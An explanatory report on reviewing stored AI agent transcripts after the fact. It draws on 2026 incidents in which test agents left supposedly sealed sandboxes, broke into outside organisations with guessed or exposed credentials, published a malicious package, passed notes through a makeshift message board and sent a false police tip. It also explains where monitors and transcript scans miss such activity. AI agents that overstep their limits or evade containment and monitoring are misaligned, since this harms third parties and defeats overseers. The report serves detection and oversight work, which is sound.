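# Reviewing AI agent transcripts after the fact to find harms that the affected organisations did not detect

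## What an agent transcript records, and why an affected organisation may see nothing

In July 2026, the AI developer Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its Claude models had broken into the live systems of three outside organisations during security tests. It reported that the two organisations it had managed to reach had not detected the intrusions. Anthropic had not noticed them at the time either, and found them later by searching the stored text of some 141,000 test runs. This kind of search is a retrospective review, in which someone examines the records of an AI system's finished work for harm that nobody saw while it was happening.

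An agent is an AI model that acts through tools, such as a command line or a web browser, over many steps and with little human input. Each action is a tool call, in which the model writes a command or request and the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result. The model then uses that result to decide its next step. Developers test agents by setting them tasks, and one attempt at a task is called a run.

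Many security tests are capture-the-flag tasks. The developer gives the agent a fictional scenario and tells it to break into another machine on the network and retrieve a hidden string, the flag. The task runs in a sandbox, a computing environment that is supposed to have no connection to outside systems, so that the attack does no harm. Developers also rely on evaluation partners, outside firms that build or host some of the tests. Anthropic's July cases all arose in the environment of one such firm, Irregular. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

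An affected organisation is any person or body outside the evaluation whose systems, data or accounts the agent reached. Reviewers usually treat runs that reached the same target as one incident, so there can be fewer incidents than harmful runs. Anthropic's three July incidents involved six runs, four of them against the same company.

### What the record holds and where it stops

The transcript is the stored record of a run. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, divide its contents into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are the task instructions, any limits on the agent and the tools available to it. The execution is a loop of reasoning (text that the model writes to itself before acting, also known as its chain of thought), tool calls and results. The outputs are the final answer and its grade. An invented run,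 in which an agent has to find out how many copies of a gardening book a town library owns, might leave this behind:

| Entry | Kind | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instructions | Find out how many copies of *The Kitchen Garden* the Millbrook town library owns. Use the web tool. Answer with a number. |
| 2 | Reasoning | The library probably has a public catalogue. A search by title should be enough. |
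| 3 | Tool call and result | Requested: the catalogue's search page for that title. Returned: a list of two editions, one with three copies and one with a single copy. |
| 4 | Reasoning | The task does not say which edition, so I will count both. |
| 5 | Answer and grade | Answer: 4. Expected answer: 4. Pass. |

Real transcripts alternate in the same way but are much longer. In a later alignment assessment of its incidents, Anthropic reported that each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work without human intervention. One run reached about 1,880 actions before the session timed out.

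The reasoning makes a transcript much more informative than an ordinary computer log. Entry 4 gives the agent's reason for a choice, which the answer alone would not reveal, and Kirgis and colleagues note that an agent's intentions often appear in this text before they show in its actions. Investigators of a human break-in rarely have the intruder's running notes. However, models do not write down everything that shapes their behaviour, so the reasoning is evidence of why an agent acted but not a full explanation.

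To judge whether an agent overstepped its limits, reviewers need to know what limits it was given. Its instructions may come partly from the designer of the test, partly from the software around the model and partly from the company that provides the model, and Kirgis and colleagues warn that it can be difficult to reconstruct exactly what an agent was shown. In long runs, the software also condenses earlier material to make room for more, so the model no longer has all of its own earlier text to work from. This compaction happened twice in the run of 1,880 actions.

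The transcript also leaves out much of the network activity. To fetch the page in entry 3, the web tool had to look up the library's network address and open a connection, which may have passed through several other machines. The transcript holds only the request and the text that came back. Network traffic is recorded in separate logs, if anyone kept them. Anthropic lists transcripts and network logs as distinct records, either of which it and Irregular could have reviewed more thoroughly. The transcript can leave out even more when an agent has a command line. A single command can start a program that contacts thousands of machines, and the transcript may then hold little more than the command and the program's output. One of Anthropic's models scanned roughly 9,000 targets during a run.

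A transcript also doesn't record what happened on the remote system, except for what that system sent back. It can show that an agent received several hundred rows from a database without showing whose rows they were, whether an alarm went off, or what the owner did next.

The transcript also ends when the run does, but the accounts, scripts and published files an agent leaves behind may last. One of Anthropic's models, for example, inserted a remote-control script into a machine belonging to strangers. A reviewer needs someone else's records to learn what happened to such a script after the transcript's final entry.

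### The same event from two sides

In the example, the library's web server would also record the request in one line, with the time, a network address, the page requested and a code for success. It writes the same kind of line whenever a resident looks up a book, so a librarian who read it could not tell that an AI model had made the request, let alone that the model was taking a test.

Harmful actions can look just as routine. In a January 2026 intrusion that Anthropic found later, the agent found a password in a file and used it to gain administrator access, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*. A log would show a correct password and a successful login. Another agent published a malicious software package, and as far as Anthropic can tell, the computers that installed it belonged to security firms whose scanners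 routinely install new packages. A recipient may also notice the activity without learning that an AI agent was responsible. Police in Philadelphia flagged a false homicide tip as spam, and about ten weeks passed before Anthropic discovered that one of its models had sent it, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

The evaluator, by contrast, holds the agent's side of every exchange, often with the agent's reasons, but may never read it. This is partly because of how developers score tests. Most agent benchmarks check only whether the final output matches the expected one. Kirgis and colleagues point out that an agent that fails through a small syntax error therefore gets the same mark as one that fails by deleting a whole branch of a project. Similarly, if an agent in a capture-the-flag test breaks into the wrong company and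 doesn't get the flag, the run counts only as a fail.

The number of transcripts also matters, because nobody reads 141,000 runs by hand when some last a day. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had monitored some high-risk evaluations, a few of them in real time, but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts after the fact. The evaluators also had no particular reason to look for outside victims, because neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the internet connection was open, and an agent in a sealed sandbox should not be able to harm anyone outside it.

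### How long intrusions usually go unnoticed

Security researchers were measuring how long intrusions go undetected well before AI agents were involved. They usually measure dwell time, the number of days between an intruder's entry and its detection. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), an annual survey by Google's security consultancy, gives a global median of 14 days for intrusions investigated in 2025, up from 11 days a year earlier. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Korean IT workers operating as insiders.

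These figures probably overstate how quickly organisations detect intrusions. Mandiant can count only the intrusions it investigated, which somebody must first have discovered, so the median excludes break-ins that nobody ever notices. The figures also describe human attackers, many of whom wanted to stay. The longest run in Anthropic's incidents lasted about 34 hours, a tenth of the median dwell time. An agent's run can end long before a typical victim notices an intruder, and after that there may be no further activity to notice.

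In 52% of Mandiant's cases the organisation first detected the evidence itself, in 34% an outsider told it, and in 14% the attacker did. Attackers announce themselves mainly because they want money, and the share of victims who learn from the attacker rises to 44% in ransomware cases. An agent looking for a flag has no ransom to demand, so the victim must either detect the intrusion itself or hear of it from someone else, such as a developer that searches its own transcripts.

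Much of Mandiant's account of why detection fails also applies to agents. Intruders who stay hidden longest tend to use legitimate credentials and tools already on the system, so their activity looks like ordinary administration. They also settle on unmonitored equipment, such as network appliances and the systems that host virtual machines, which often cannot run the software companies use to monitor laptops and servers. Security teams dismiss minor alerts because they are looking for dramatic ones.

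Some attackers also wipe the logs. Anthropic says it found no attempt by its models to conceal evidence, so if its account is right, this reason does not apply to its incidents. According to Anthropic, the models in the July cases got in by basic means, such as weak passwords and services that required no password. An organisation with a weak password on a public system probably does not watch that system closely either, but Anthropic has not named the organisations, so outsiders cannot check.

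Organisations also delete their logs, often before an intrusion is discovered. Ninety days is a standard retention period, which Mandiant contrasts with intrusions through one stealthy piece of malware that lasted 393 days on average. Mandiant's Kutscher (2026) warns in *M-Trends 2026* that victims whose logs don't go back far enough cannot see how the intruder first got in or how far the intrusion went. A late transcript review can have the same problem. Anthropic identified the January intrusion in August, when an organisation that kept its logs for 90 days would no longer have had any from the day it happened.

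### Review, monitoring and incident response

Ordinary incident response begins with a known victim. Someone at the organisation sees an alert, preserves the logs and works back from the damage to whoever caused it. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, discovered the best-known AI intrusion of July 2026 this way. OpenAI models under test broke into the platform, and Hugging Face detected them with its own AI models, according to BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026). OpenAI's models had exploited a previously unknown vulnerability, a far more advanced technique than the use of guessable passwords in Anthropic's cases, yet Hugging Face detected the intrusion and the victims in Anthropic's cases did not. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that the victim's defences can matter more to detection than the skill of the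 attack.

Retrospective review starts instead with a known agent and its record. The reviewer must work out from the tool calls whether there was a victim and who it was. Since most runs harm nobody, the work is largely searching. A search is measured by its recall, the share of harmful runs it finds, and its precision, the share of flagged runs that are harmful. A search that flags every run has perfect recall but is useless, because people would still have to read everything.

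Live monitoring uses much the same material while the agent is still running, so it can raise an alarm or stop the agent. After the July incidents, Anthropic built an automated classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the tool call from running, ends the task and alerts a human. Anthropic also runs "offline" monitors over stored transcripts. These may be automatic and frequent, but they are a form of retrospective review because they check transcripts after the event.

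Only live monitoring can prevent harm, but it has to judge each action on what has happened so far, and a false alarm ends a legitimate test. A retrospective reviewer can read the whole run, compare it with other runs, and search the same records again when someone thinks of a better question. Capture-the-flag tasks are especially hard to monitor live because the agent is supposed to break into machines, so the monitor needs to know which machines are in scope. Anthropic now asks its partners to give their monitors the scope of the exercise and to state it in every prompt. The prompts in its own incidents had not limited where the models could look for the flag.

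## What prompts a review, and who noticed first

Retrospective reviews usually need a trigger, and in 2026 it often came from outside the company that held the transcripts. The table compares four cases from that year, three of which involve models from OpenAI or Anthropic. In the fourth, an independent researcher's agent got into the systems of WorkOS, which supplies infrastructure to software developers.

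| Case | First known harm | Discovered | Who noticed first | What prompted the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | By 16 July (Hugging Face); 20 July (OpenAI) | Hugging Face | An alert about OpenAI's own systems, then contact with Hugging Face |
| Other accounts that OpenAI's agents used | 9 July | 20 to 28 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face | The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in |
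| Anthropic's three incidents | April | 24 July | Anthropic | OpenAI's public disclosure |
| WorkOS | 25 October | 30 October | A WorkOS employee | Unusually heavy querying of customer records |

### How OpenAI learned that the agents were its own

On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the company had detected an intrusion into its live systems by an autonomous AI agent system earlier that week. The agents had first broken in on 11 July, so Hugging Face detected the intrusion within five days. OpenAI did not notice it until 20 July, although the agents were running on its own computers and it held their transcripts.

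OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 gives the sequence of events. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. Two days later, one of OpenAI's security tools flagged odd requests involving credentials for Artifactory, a software store that OpenAI hosted so that agents in sandboxes could install packages without accessing the internet. Staff traced the requests to a run of ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software vulnerabilities, but saw no connection with Hugging Face.

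On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its intruder had taken them. It also told OpenAI that the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory had turned up in its own investigation. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, a reconstruction from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, Willison (2026) says his favourite detail is that OpenAI called to report stolen credentials and learned that it was responsible for the theft.

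In its disclosure the next day, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is true of the alert on 19 July, but according to the technical report, the agents set it off through attacks on OpenAI's own infrastructure that contributed nothing to the Hugging Face break-in. If they had attacked only Hugging Face, the alert might never have gone off.

Reuters reported that OpenAI noticed nothing until well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI knew about it. OpenAI replied that the story contained inaccuracies but did not elaborate, according to Khaleej Times' *How OpenAI's rogue agent compromised a customer at a second tech firm* (2026). OpenAI's later report supports Reuters on at least the order of events, since it puts the alert three days after Hugging Face's announcement.

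### The warnings OpenAI already had

OpenAI staff had seen parts of the problem well before July. From 12 May, agents that were supposed to work separately had been using Artifactory as an improvised message board to leave each other notes. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the board, as well as agents reaching the internet when they should not have.

On 27 June a security tool reported a scan for open services on OpenAI's research network. Staff linked the scan to an ExploitGym run and identified the message board, but the on-call team advised that the run did not need to stop. A week later the agents' activity overloaded Artifactory and it went down. Staff investigating the outage found an unauthorised user account and signs that someone had gained administrator-level control. They took Artifactory offline and blocked the known way in. OpenAI resumed its security evaluations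 on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Staff investigating the 27 June alert had identified the board about a week earlier, so OpenAI had the information it needed, but it had not reached the people who could have halted the evaluations. Several people had noticed parts of the hacking, so a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express slightly overstates the case when it describes two months of hacking "without anyone realizing what the agents were doing". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is more accurate in saying that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others.

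The date of the first harm also depends on what counts as harm. On 13 May an OpenAI agent looked for a missing file using a Hugging Face access token that its owner had accidentally exposed online. On 26 May agents used six more such tokens, created a repository on the site and set up a small program there to relay web traffic. OpenAI says it has no evidence connecting the events of 26 May with the July break-in. Even so, its agents were using other people's Hugging Face credentials two months before Hugging Face detected anything.

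### The other accounts

OpenAI found more affected accounts once it was investigating. On 28 July it reported that agents had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face incident. The agents used one account to relay traffic and stage material and another to store data, and they only read from the other two. OpenAI added that agents had accessed "a few accounts" in other evaluations, but did not name the services or give dates. It said it was notifying the services' owners and had seen no sign of wider damage to the services.

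Hugging Face's investigators had also come across the storage account that OpenAI found on 20 July. On 28 July, Hugging Face published a timeline in which the agents first took over a sandbox at an unnamed hosting provider. Akshat Bubna, chief technology officer of the cloud company Modal, then told Reuters that the sandbox belonged to one of Modal's customers, who had left it open to anyone on the internet. Modal says the agents did not compromise its own platform.

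A known victim made these discoveries easier because it gave investigators specific credentials, accounts and dates to search for, each of which could lead to another organisation.

Outsiders have checked only part of the account. OpenAI let researchers from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, examine its agents' records, but The Indian Express reports that OpenAI limited them to the week of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI is the only source for what happened in May and June, including who saw the message board and what they did about it.

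### Anthropic goes looking

OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own records for whether Claude had also reached the internet from test environments that should have been sealed. Anthropic began its review on 23 July. That same day, it found transcripts in which Claude might have done so, and it stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations. By 24 July it had identified all three incidents.

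The earliest of the three cases dated from April, so the evidence had been in storage for about three months. Anthropic then found it in roughly a day. The review may have missed subtler cases, but these three were evidently not hard to find once someone asked whether an agent had got online.

In one of the three, an outside organisation had reacted much sooner. A Claude model published the malicious software package on PyPI, the public Python registry, and the registry's automatic security systems removed it about an hour later. That removal did not lead Anthropic to look at the run that produced the package. Anthropic informed PyPI about the incident after its own review.

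Anthropic says that it and Irregular could have exposed the problem earlier by testing every possible route to the internet before the evaluations started, monitoring the logs in real time, and reviewing the stored records more closely. These are ordinary precautions, which is why outside experts were so critical. Ciaran Martin, former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Gallagher, Manson and Robertson of Bloomberg that many in his field would see the failure as "sloppy". Security firms routinely test dangerous tools in sandboxes, and Martin said a firm that made similar mistakes could face lawsuits and perhaps regulatory action.

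Jake Williams, a former hacker for the US National Security Agency, called it negligence and said that neither company had initially detected the breaches itself. That is fair for Anthropic. But OpenAI's tools did raise alarms about the agents' behaviour inside its network, and the failure was more in how staff responded.

Anthropic calls its review proactive, in contrast to OpenAI's experience, because no victim had complained. It chose to search and published what it found, but it searched because a competitor had just admitted to a similar failure. Casar (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, makes this point in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive and argues that nothing in the company's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. He also complains that Anthropic had not answered whether anyone there or at Irregular saw unusual network traffic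 before 23 July. That is a good question, given how much OpenAI's staff turned out to have seen.

Gregory Allen, a former director of strategy and policy at the US Defense Department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told Gallagher and colleagues that "Anthropic found these hacks because they started looking for them" and that nobody knows how widespread autonomous AI hacking is. If he is right, the known incidents partly reflect which developers have searched. A developer with no reported incidents may have run safer tests, or may never have checked. Anthropic urged other developers to do similar reviews, and by early September Meta had reported a smaller case of its own, according to The Indian Express.

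### A victim that noticed the volume

The WorkOS case began with a security researcher who was testing ARTEX, a framework in which a person sets a goal and AI agents plan and carry out an attack to reach it. The researcher's agent left its sandbox and got into an internal tool used by WorkOS's sales staff. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS Says AI Agent Escaped Researcher's Sandbox and Pulled Customer Records* (2026), citing the company's security bulletin, dates the first access to 25 October. The tool was open to the internet and accepted an easily guessed credential that developers had meant only for use on their own machines.

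Nobody at WorkOS noticed the agent's activity for five days. On 30 October the agent was able to copy customer records in bulk because the tool did not limit how quickly anyone could request them. That day an employee noticed an unusually high number of queries to the customer database, and WorkOS traced them to the tool, but the agent had already finished copying. The records included customers' contact details, summaries of sales calls and excerpts from support conversations. WorkOS lists its slow detection as one of four security gaps behind the incident.

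The employee had noticed the volume of requests rather than the break-in. An agent that took a few records a day might have gone unnoticed for much longer, as might one that entered, found nothing useful for its task and left. Anthropic's most serious incident involved several hundred rows from a database, which may have been too few to stand out.

WorkOS also had no obvious reason to suspect an evaluation. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) reports that criminals and state-linked groups adopted ARTEX within weeks of its release, so even a victim that recognised the tool might well have assumed a deliberate attack. After WorkOS published a notice on 2 November, the researcher came forward and accepted responsibility. The notice may have prompted the researcher to check the agent's records, although they may already have known. The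 researcher's request details and timestamps matched WorkOS's logs. According to WorkOS, the researcher says the agent escaped by accident, but neither has publicly explained how it got out.

### The case for reviewing on a schedule

Victims discovered harm fastest in these cases. Hugging Face and WorkOS each took about five days or less, while Anthropic took three months to find the earliest of its July incidents and about seven months to find the January one it identified in August. But a developer cannot rely on victims to report harm, because some don't notice it, like the two that Anthropic contacted in July.

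Waiting for another developer's disclosure is also unreliable. Anthropic started looking because OpenAI went public, and OpenAI had confirmed its part in the break-in with information from Hugging Face. OpenAI might have confirmed it without that help, since its own alert had led it to the stolen credentials. Still, the organisations in Anthropic's cases learned of their intrusions through events at companies they may have had no connection to.

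Lowenstein Sandler, an American law firm that advises companies on AI incidents, argues that keeping records is not enough unless someone is due to read them at a set time or after a defined trigger. The firm wrongly includes Hugging Face among the victims that failed to notice the harm, but its argument holds for Anthropic's transcripts, which no one read until there was a disclosure elsewhere.

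Searching on a schedule roughly limits how long an incident goes unnoticed. If a developer searches its new transcripts every week, and the search works, it will find an incident within about a week plus the time the search takes. Finding incidents sooner could also prevent later harm. According to Casar's letter, one of Anthropic's three incidents happened in June. If Anthropic had found the April incident in May, it would have learned that Irregular's environment was connected to the internet and could have closed the connection before the June run.

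Knowing what to search for is difficult. Anthropic's July review worked quickly because OpenAI's disclosure had shown reviewers what to look for. Reviewers running a routine search in May might have looked for cheating on the test and ignored outside addresses. A scheduled review therefore has to check the assumptions behind the evaluation as well as the agent's behaviour, starting with whether the sandbox was really closed.

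A review also needs someone with authority to act on the result. Lowenstein Sandler advises companies to decide who reviews their logs and alerts, how often, and what triggers a review. OpenAI's experience in June suggests they should also decide who can stop the runs. Its staff investigated an alert and found the message board within days of the agents taking control of Artifactory, but the evaluation continued.

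## Choosing the transcripts and scanning them

A review can only find harm in the transcripts it covers. In July, Anthropic searched 141,006 cybersecurity runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR to examine, Anthropic found another batch of online runs that the July search had not covered. That batch contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's system.

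Anthropic says it relied on an "agentic search" because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. In such a search, an AI agent decides which files to open and what to look for next, whereas an ordinary program works through every file in order. An agentic search is fast, but it can leave files unopened without anyone noticing. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the search missed the fourth case among the 141,000 transcripts, while SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that the review missed a separate batch. Anthropic's wording fits SecurityWeek's version better, so the January transcript was probably never read, and a better list of transcripts would have helped.

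The list was weak because Anthropic was investigating a mistake about internet access and relied on its own understanding of internet access to decide where to look. In June, Anthropic and Irregular both still thought the environments were closed, so a list of online runs drawn up then would have left out every run that turned out to be harmful. By late July Anthropic knew about only some of the open connections, and its list left out runs that had the others. According to the passage of Anthropic's report that Infosecurity Magazine quotes, the January agent got online by the same route as the agent in one of the July incidents. If Anthropic had listed every run in which that route was open, it might well have found the January incident in July.

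### Listing every run

It is safer to build the list of runs from infrastructure and billing records, which exist whether or not anyone believed the sandbox was sealed off from the network. Every run uses a machine and calls a model at each step. The infrastructure system records the machine starting up, and the billing system records the tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, which developers count to measure and charge for usage.

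In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) describe software that makes such a list easy to produce. It can give each task its own isolated machine, and it attaches the task's identifier to every model call so that anyone can later group the calls by run. They ran nine models on nine benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 runs.

The reviewer can then compare the counts. If the billing system shows 10,000 runs in March and the archive holds 9,600 transcripts, someone has to account for the other 400. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, METR and elsewhere, includes a small version of this check, confirming that every pairing of a model and a test had the same number of runs.

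The same guide recommends removing incomplete runs and filtering out personal information before the analysis. Those steps make sense for measuring a model's skill, but they are risky when looking for victims. The January run ended only when the model used up its computing budget, and another of Anthropic's harmful runs timed out. A filter that kept only completed runs might have dropped both. Personal information in a transcript may also be the best evidence of whom the agent affected, so it is better to restrict who can see it than to delete it before the search.

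Some transcripts are easy to overlook because of where they are stored. An agent can hand part of its work to other agents, called subagents, whose logs may be in separate files. An evaluation partner may have transcripts that the developer lacks, and the developer can check its own count of runs against the partner's. Older transcripts can be missed too. Anthropic has run cybersecurity evaluations since February 2025, so a full list compiled in July 2026 would have gone back nearly a year and a half.

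Someone should also test whether the environments were really closed, preferably someone who did not build them. That person can restart each environment from its saved configuration and try to contact an outside server from every machine the agent could use. A failed connection now does not prove that the environment was closed in January, because the configuration may have changed. In that case, the reviewer has to rely on old network logs or on any replies from outside machines recorded in the transcripts.

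### The scan of 481 million transcripts

After the January incident, Anthropic selected roughly 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many as in July, in what it called "an intentionally wide net". They included everything from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, as well as subagent logs and transcripts from reinforcement learning environments, where models practise tasks during training and receive rewards for succeeding. Anthropic also included "many" evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, but not necessarily all of them, so this list may have had gaps as well.

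Anthropic scanned the transcripts in two stages. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public IP addresses, the numbers that identify machines on the open internet. This left 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9% of the total. Claude then read those and found the four known incidents again and, according to Anthropic, no others "of similar or worse severity". Finding the known incidents was a useful but fairly easy test, since Anthropic knew what they looked like when it designed the scan.

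A filter for addresses can only catch runs that leave an address in the text, and a script that contacts many outside machines may print none of their addresses. The software around the model may also cut long output short and remove the lines that contain the addresses. An agent may reach the internet through an internal machine that forwards its requests, in which case the transcript shows only the internal address. Claude never reads the transcripts that the filter drops, so any harms in them are missing from the final result.

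Claude could also overlook a short episode in a very long transcript, or accept an agent's claim that its targets were simulated. It might also have been reading only for serious break-ins. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that, according to the White House, Anthropic discovered further incidents involving government and other systems in late September. In some of them, Claude submitted forms it should not have submitted or bypassed restrictions to reach public data. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* traces these discoveries to the transcript review that Anthropic began in July.

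Anthropic considers these cases much less serious than the earlier ones, so its claim about the 481 million transcripts may still be accurate. But outsiders who read that claim in September could not tell whether Anthropic had looked for less serious cases and found none, or had not looked for them. A developer that reports a clean scan should therefore publish the question it used to scan the transcripts.

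### How many false alarms people would have to read

Even an accurate scanner raises many false alarms when it reads millions of transcripts. If Claude wrongly flagged 0.1% of the 9.2 million, people would have to read about 9,200 harmless transcripts. At ten minutes each, that would take more than 1,500 hours, most of a working year for one person. Anthropic's four incidents involved seven runs, so even if Claude flagged all seven, reviewers would find about one harmful run for every 1,300 harmless ones, a precision below 0.1%.

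Kirgis and colleagues argue that a search for rare, dangerous events should err on the side of flagging too much. Their example is a coding agent that deletes a database. Deletions are rare and easy to confirm, so missing one is much worse than checking a false alarm. This is good advice for a few thousand transcripts, but with millions, the false alarms can take so long to read that a developer notifies the real victims late.

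A different model can reread the flagged transcripts so that people have fewer to check. If it correctly dismissed 95% of the false alarms, people would have only 460 transcripts left to read. But each added model can also dismiss real cases. If two models each catch 90% of harmful runs and their errors are independent, only 81% of harmful runs will reach a person. In practice, two models may well misjudge the same transcripts, so the second might remove fewer false alarms than expected. Dubois and colleagues suggest instead using several models and having a person read any transcript on which they disagree. This misses fewer real cases but leaves people more to read.

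### What machine reading costs

The leaderboard project's logs contain about 2.5 billion tokens, or some 115,000 per run, which gives a rough idea of transcript length. The table shows the cost of having a model read transcripts of that length once, at the list prices Kapoor and colleagues recorded in September 2025. It excludes the small cost of the model's written answer.

| Model reading the transcripts | Price per million tokens read | 141,006 transcripts | 9.2 million | 481 million |
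|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $0.10 | $1,600 | $106,000 | $5.5 million |
| GPT-5 | $1.25 | $20,000 | $1.3 million | $69 million |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | $15 | $240,000 | $16 million | $830 million |

Prices have changed since then, sometimes sharply. The price of OpenAI's o3 model had already fallen by 80% since its release. A developer that uses its own model pays only for computing. Still, the table shows why Anthropic needed a filter for the larger scan, since reading everything would have cost about fifty times as much as reading the 9.2 million.

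The July list was small enough for a model to read in full. Cybersecurity runs can be much longer than the leaderboard's average, and Dubois and colleagues allowed up to 2.5 million tokens per run in their tests. If all 141,006 runs had been that long, GPT-5 could still have read them for about $440,000, which a leading AI developer could afford. Cost is therefore unlikely to be why Anthropic relied on an agentic search, and the reasons Anthropic gives are volume and speed.

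Kirgis and colleagues argue that reading transcripts is cheap compared with running an agent, because the agent has to process its growing transcript again at every step while the reader goes through it only a few times. They are replying to evaluators who say that repeated reading by the best models costs too much, and that they would learn more by spending the money on extra tests. The leaderboard's figures support the reply, since its runs cost about $40,000 altogether, or $1.84 each, while GPT-5 could read an average transcript for about 14 cents.

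### Writing the question

Dubois and colleagues use the term "scanner" for any automated method of finding patterns in transcripts. A scanner can be a simple text search or a language model given a question to answer. "Did the agent cause harm?" is too vague for either. Kirgis and colleagues recommend starting with a broad question, reading example transcripts to see where the question is unclear, and narrowing it to a set of conditions that a run must meet. These conditions, written out for a model to apply, form a rubric.

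A rubric for the kind of harm in Anthropic's cases might have three conditions:

- A machine outside the exercise responded to the agent.
- The agent had no permission to use that machine in the way it did.
- The agent logged in, ran a command, or copied or changed something there.

The invented run in which an agent looked up a gardening book meets only the first condition, because the library's website responded and anyone is allowed to search its catalogue. A scanner that checked only for outside contact would flag that run and every permitted download. The second condition depends on the agent's instructions and the scope of the exercise. Dubois and colleagues advise adding this information when the transcript lacks it.

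Their guide shows the whole process with a simpler question, whether an agent refused to do its task. They had run models on Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, and the scores were unexpectedly low. When they read some of the failures, they saw agents refusing to take key steps because these were "too dangerous". The researchers then searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". They found a few cases, but models refused in many ways and some clear refusals contained none of these words.

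They wrote a rubric with four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal, and piloted it on ten transcripts and then on ten more. Sometimes the scanner carried on with the agent's task instead of grading the transcript, so they changed the instructions to make its job clear. A pilot this small takes almost no effort, and it can catch a fault that could otherwise spoil a scan of millions of transcripts.

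Keyword search is the better tool for anything with a fixed form, such as an IP address or a standard error message. It is very cheap, it gives the same result every time, and a reviewer can see exactly why it matched. A model applying a rubric can recognise the same behaviour in different words, but it costs more and, as Dubois and colleagues found, sometimes reports material that is not in the transcript. They recommend having the model explain its reasoning before it gives a verdict and cite the passage it relies on, so that a person can check the claim quickly. They also suggest adding an "other" category for cases that the rubric's writer did not foresee.

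Long transcripts are also a problem because language models are worse at noticing things in the middle of a long text. The usual remedy is to split the transcript into pieces. But an agent might find a password in the second hour and use it in the twentieth, and neither piece alone would show a break-in. A scan for harm therefore needs a way to combine evidence from different pieces, for example by having a model read short summaries of all of them in order.

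### Checking the scanner by hand

Before trusting a scanner, researchers compare its verdicts with those of people who read the same transcripts. Dubois and colleagues tested the refusal scanner this way on 400 transcripts. It scored 0.998 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall, and it chose the right category of the four 99% of the time.

These are excellent results, but refusals are fairly easy to recognise, and one of the researchers labelled the transcripts. The team also changed a definition after seeing the results and reran the scanner on the same transcripts. Kirgis and colleagues recommend testing the final rubric on transcripts that were not used to write it, since a rubric can end up fitting the examples its writer has already seen. Dubois and colleagues chose to check a quarter of their dataset, but they list the right sample size as an open question. A very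 large review could not check the same share, since a quarter of 9.2 million transcripts would be 2.3 million.

The leaderboard project tested its scanners on less clear-cut behaviour. Kapoor and colleagues used Docent, a tool in which a language model looks for runs that match a rubric. GPT-5 did the reading. They usually refined a simple question into a full decision tree, and then checked some of the flagged runs by hand:

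| Benchmark | What the rubric looked for | Flagged runs checked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench (web research) | Breaking the task's instructions | 49 | 0.87 |
| CORE-Bench (reproducing scientific results) | Checking its own work | 31 | 1.00 |
| TAU-bench (airline customer service) | Breaking the user's instructions | 36 | 0.94 |

The samples are small. A scanner whose flags were right only 91% of the time would still get 31 in a row right about once in twenty attempts. On AssistantBench, the team also had a second model, Claude Sonnet 4, apply the rubric. Its agreement with GPT-5 was 0.82, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is encouraging, although both models could agree and still be wrong.

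A bigger difficulty is that these behaviours were common. The AssistantBench rubric flagged 67% of failed runs and 45% of successful ones. If a scanner flags half of all transcripts and 13% of its flags are wrong, it wrongly flags 6.5% of all transcripts, or about 600,000 in a scan of 9.2 million. A rubric about break-ins would probably do better, since a break-in is more clear-cut than a broken instruction. Even so, a developer cannot assume that a scanner with good precision on common behaviour will work for rare harm.

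Kapoor and colleagues measured precision but not recall because checking a flag is much easier than reading long, complicated transcripts for something the scanner missed. For a harm review, missed cases matter more than false flags. Dubois and colleagues therefore advise reading a sample of the transcripts that the scanner did not flag. When real examples are too rare to test a scanner properly, they suggest adding artificial ones.

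### Looking without a fixed question

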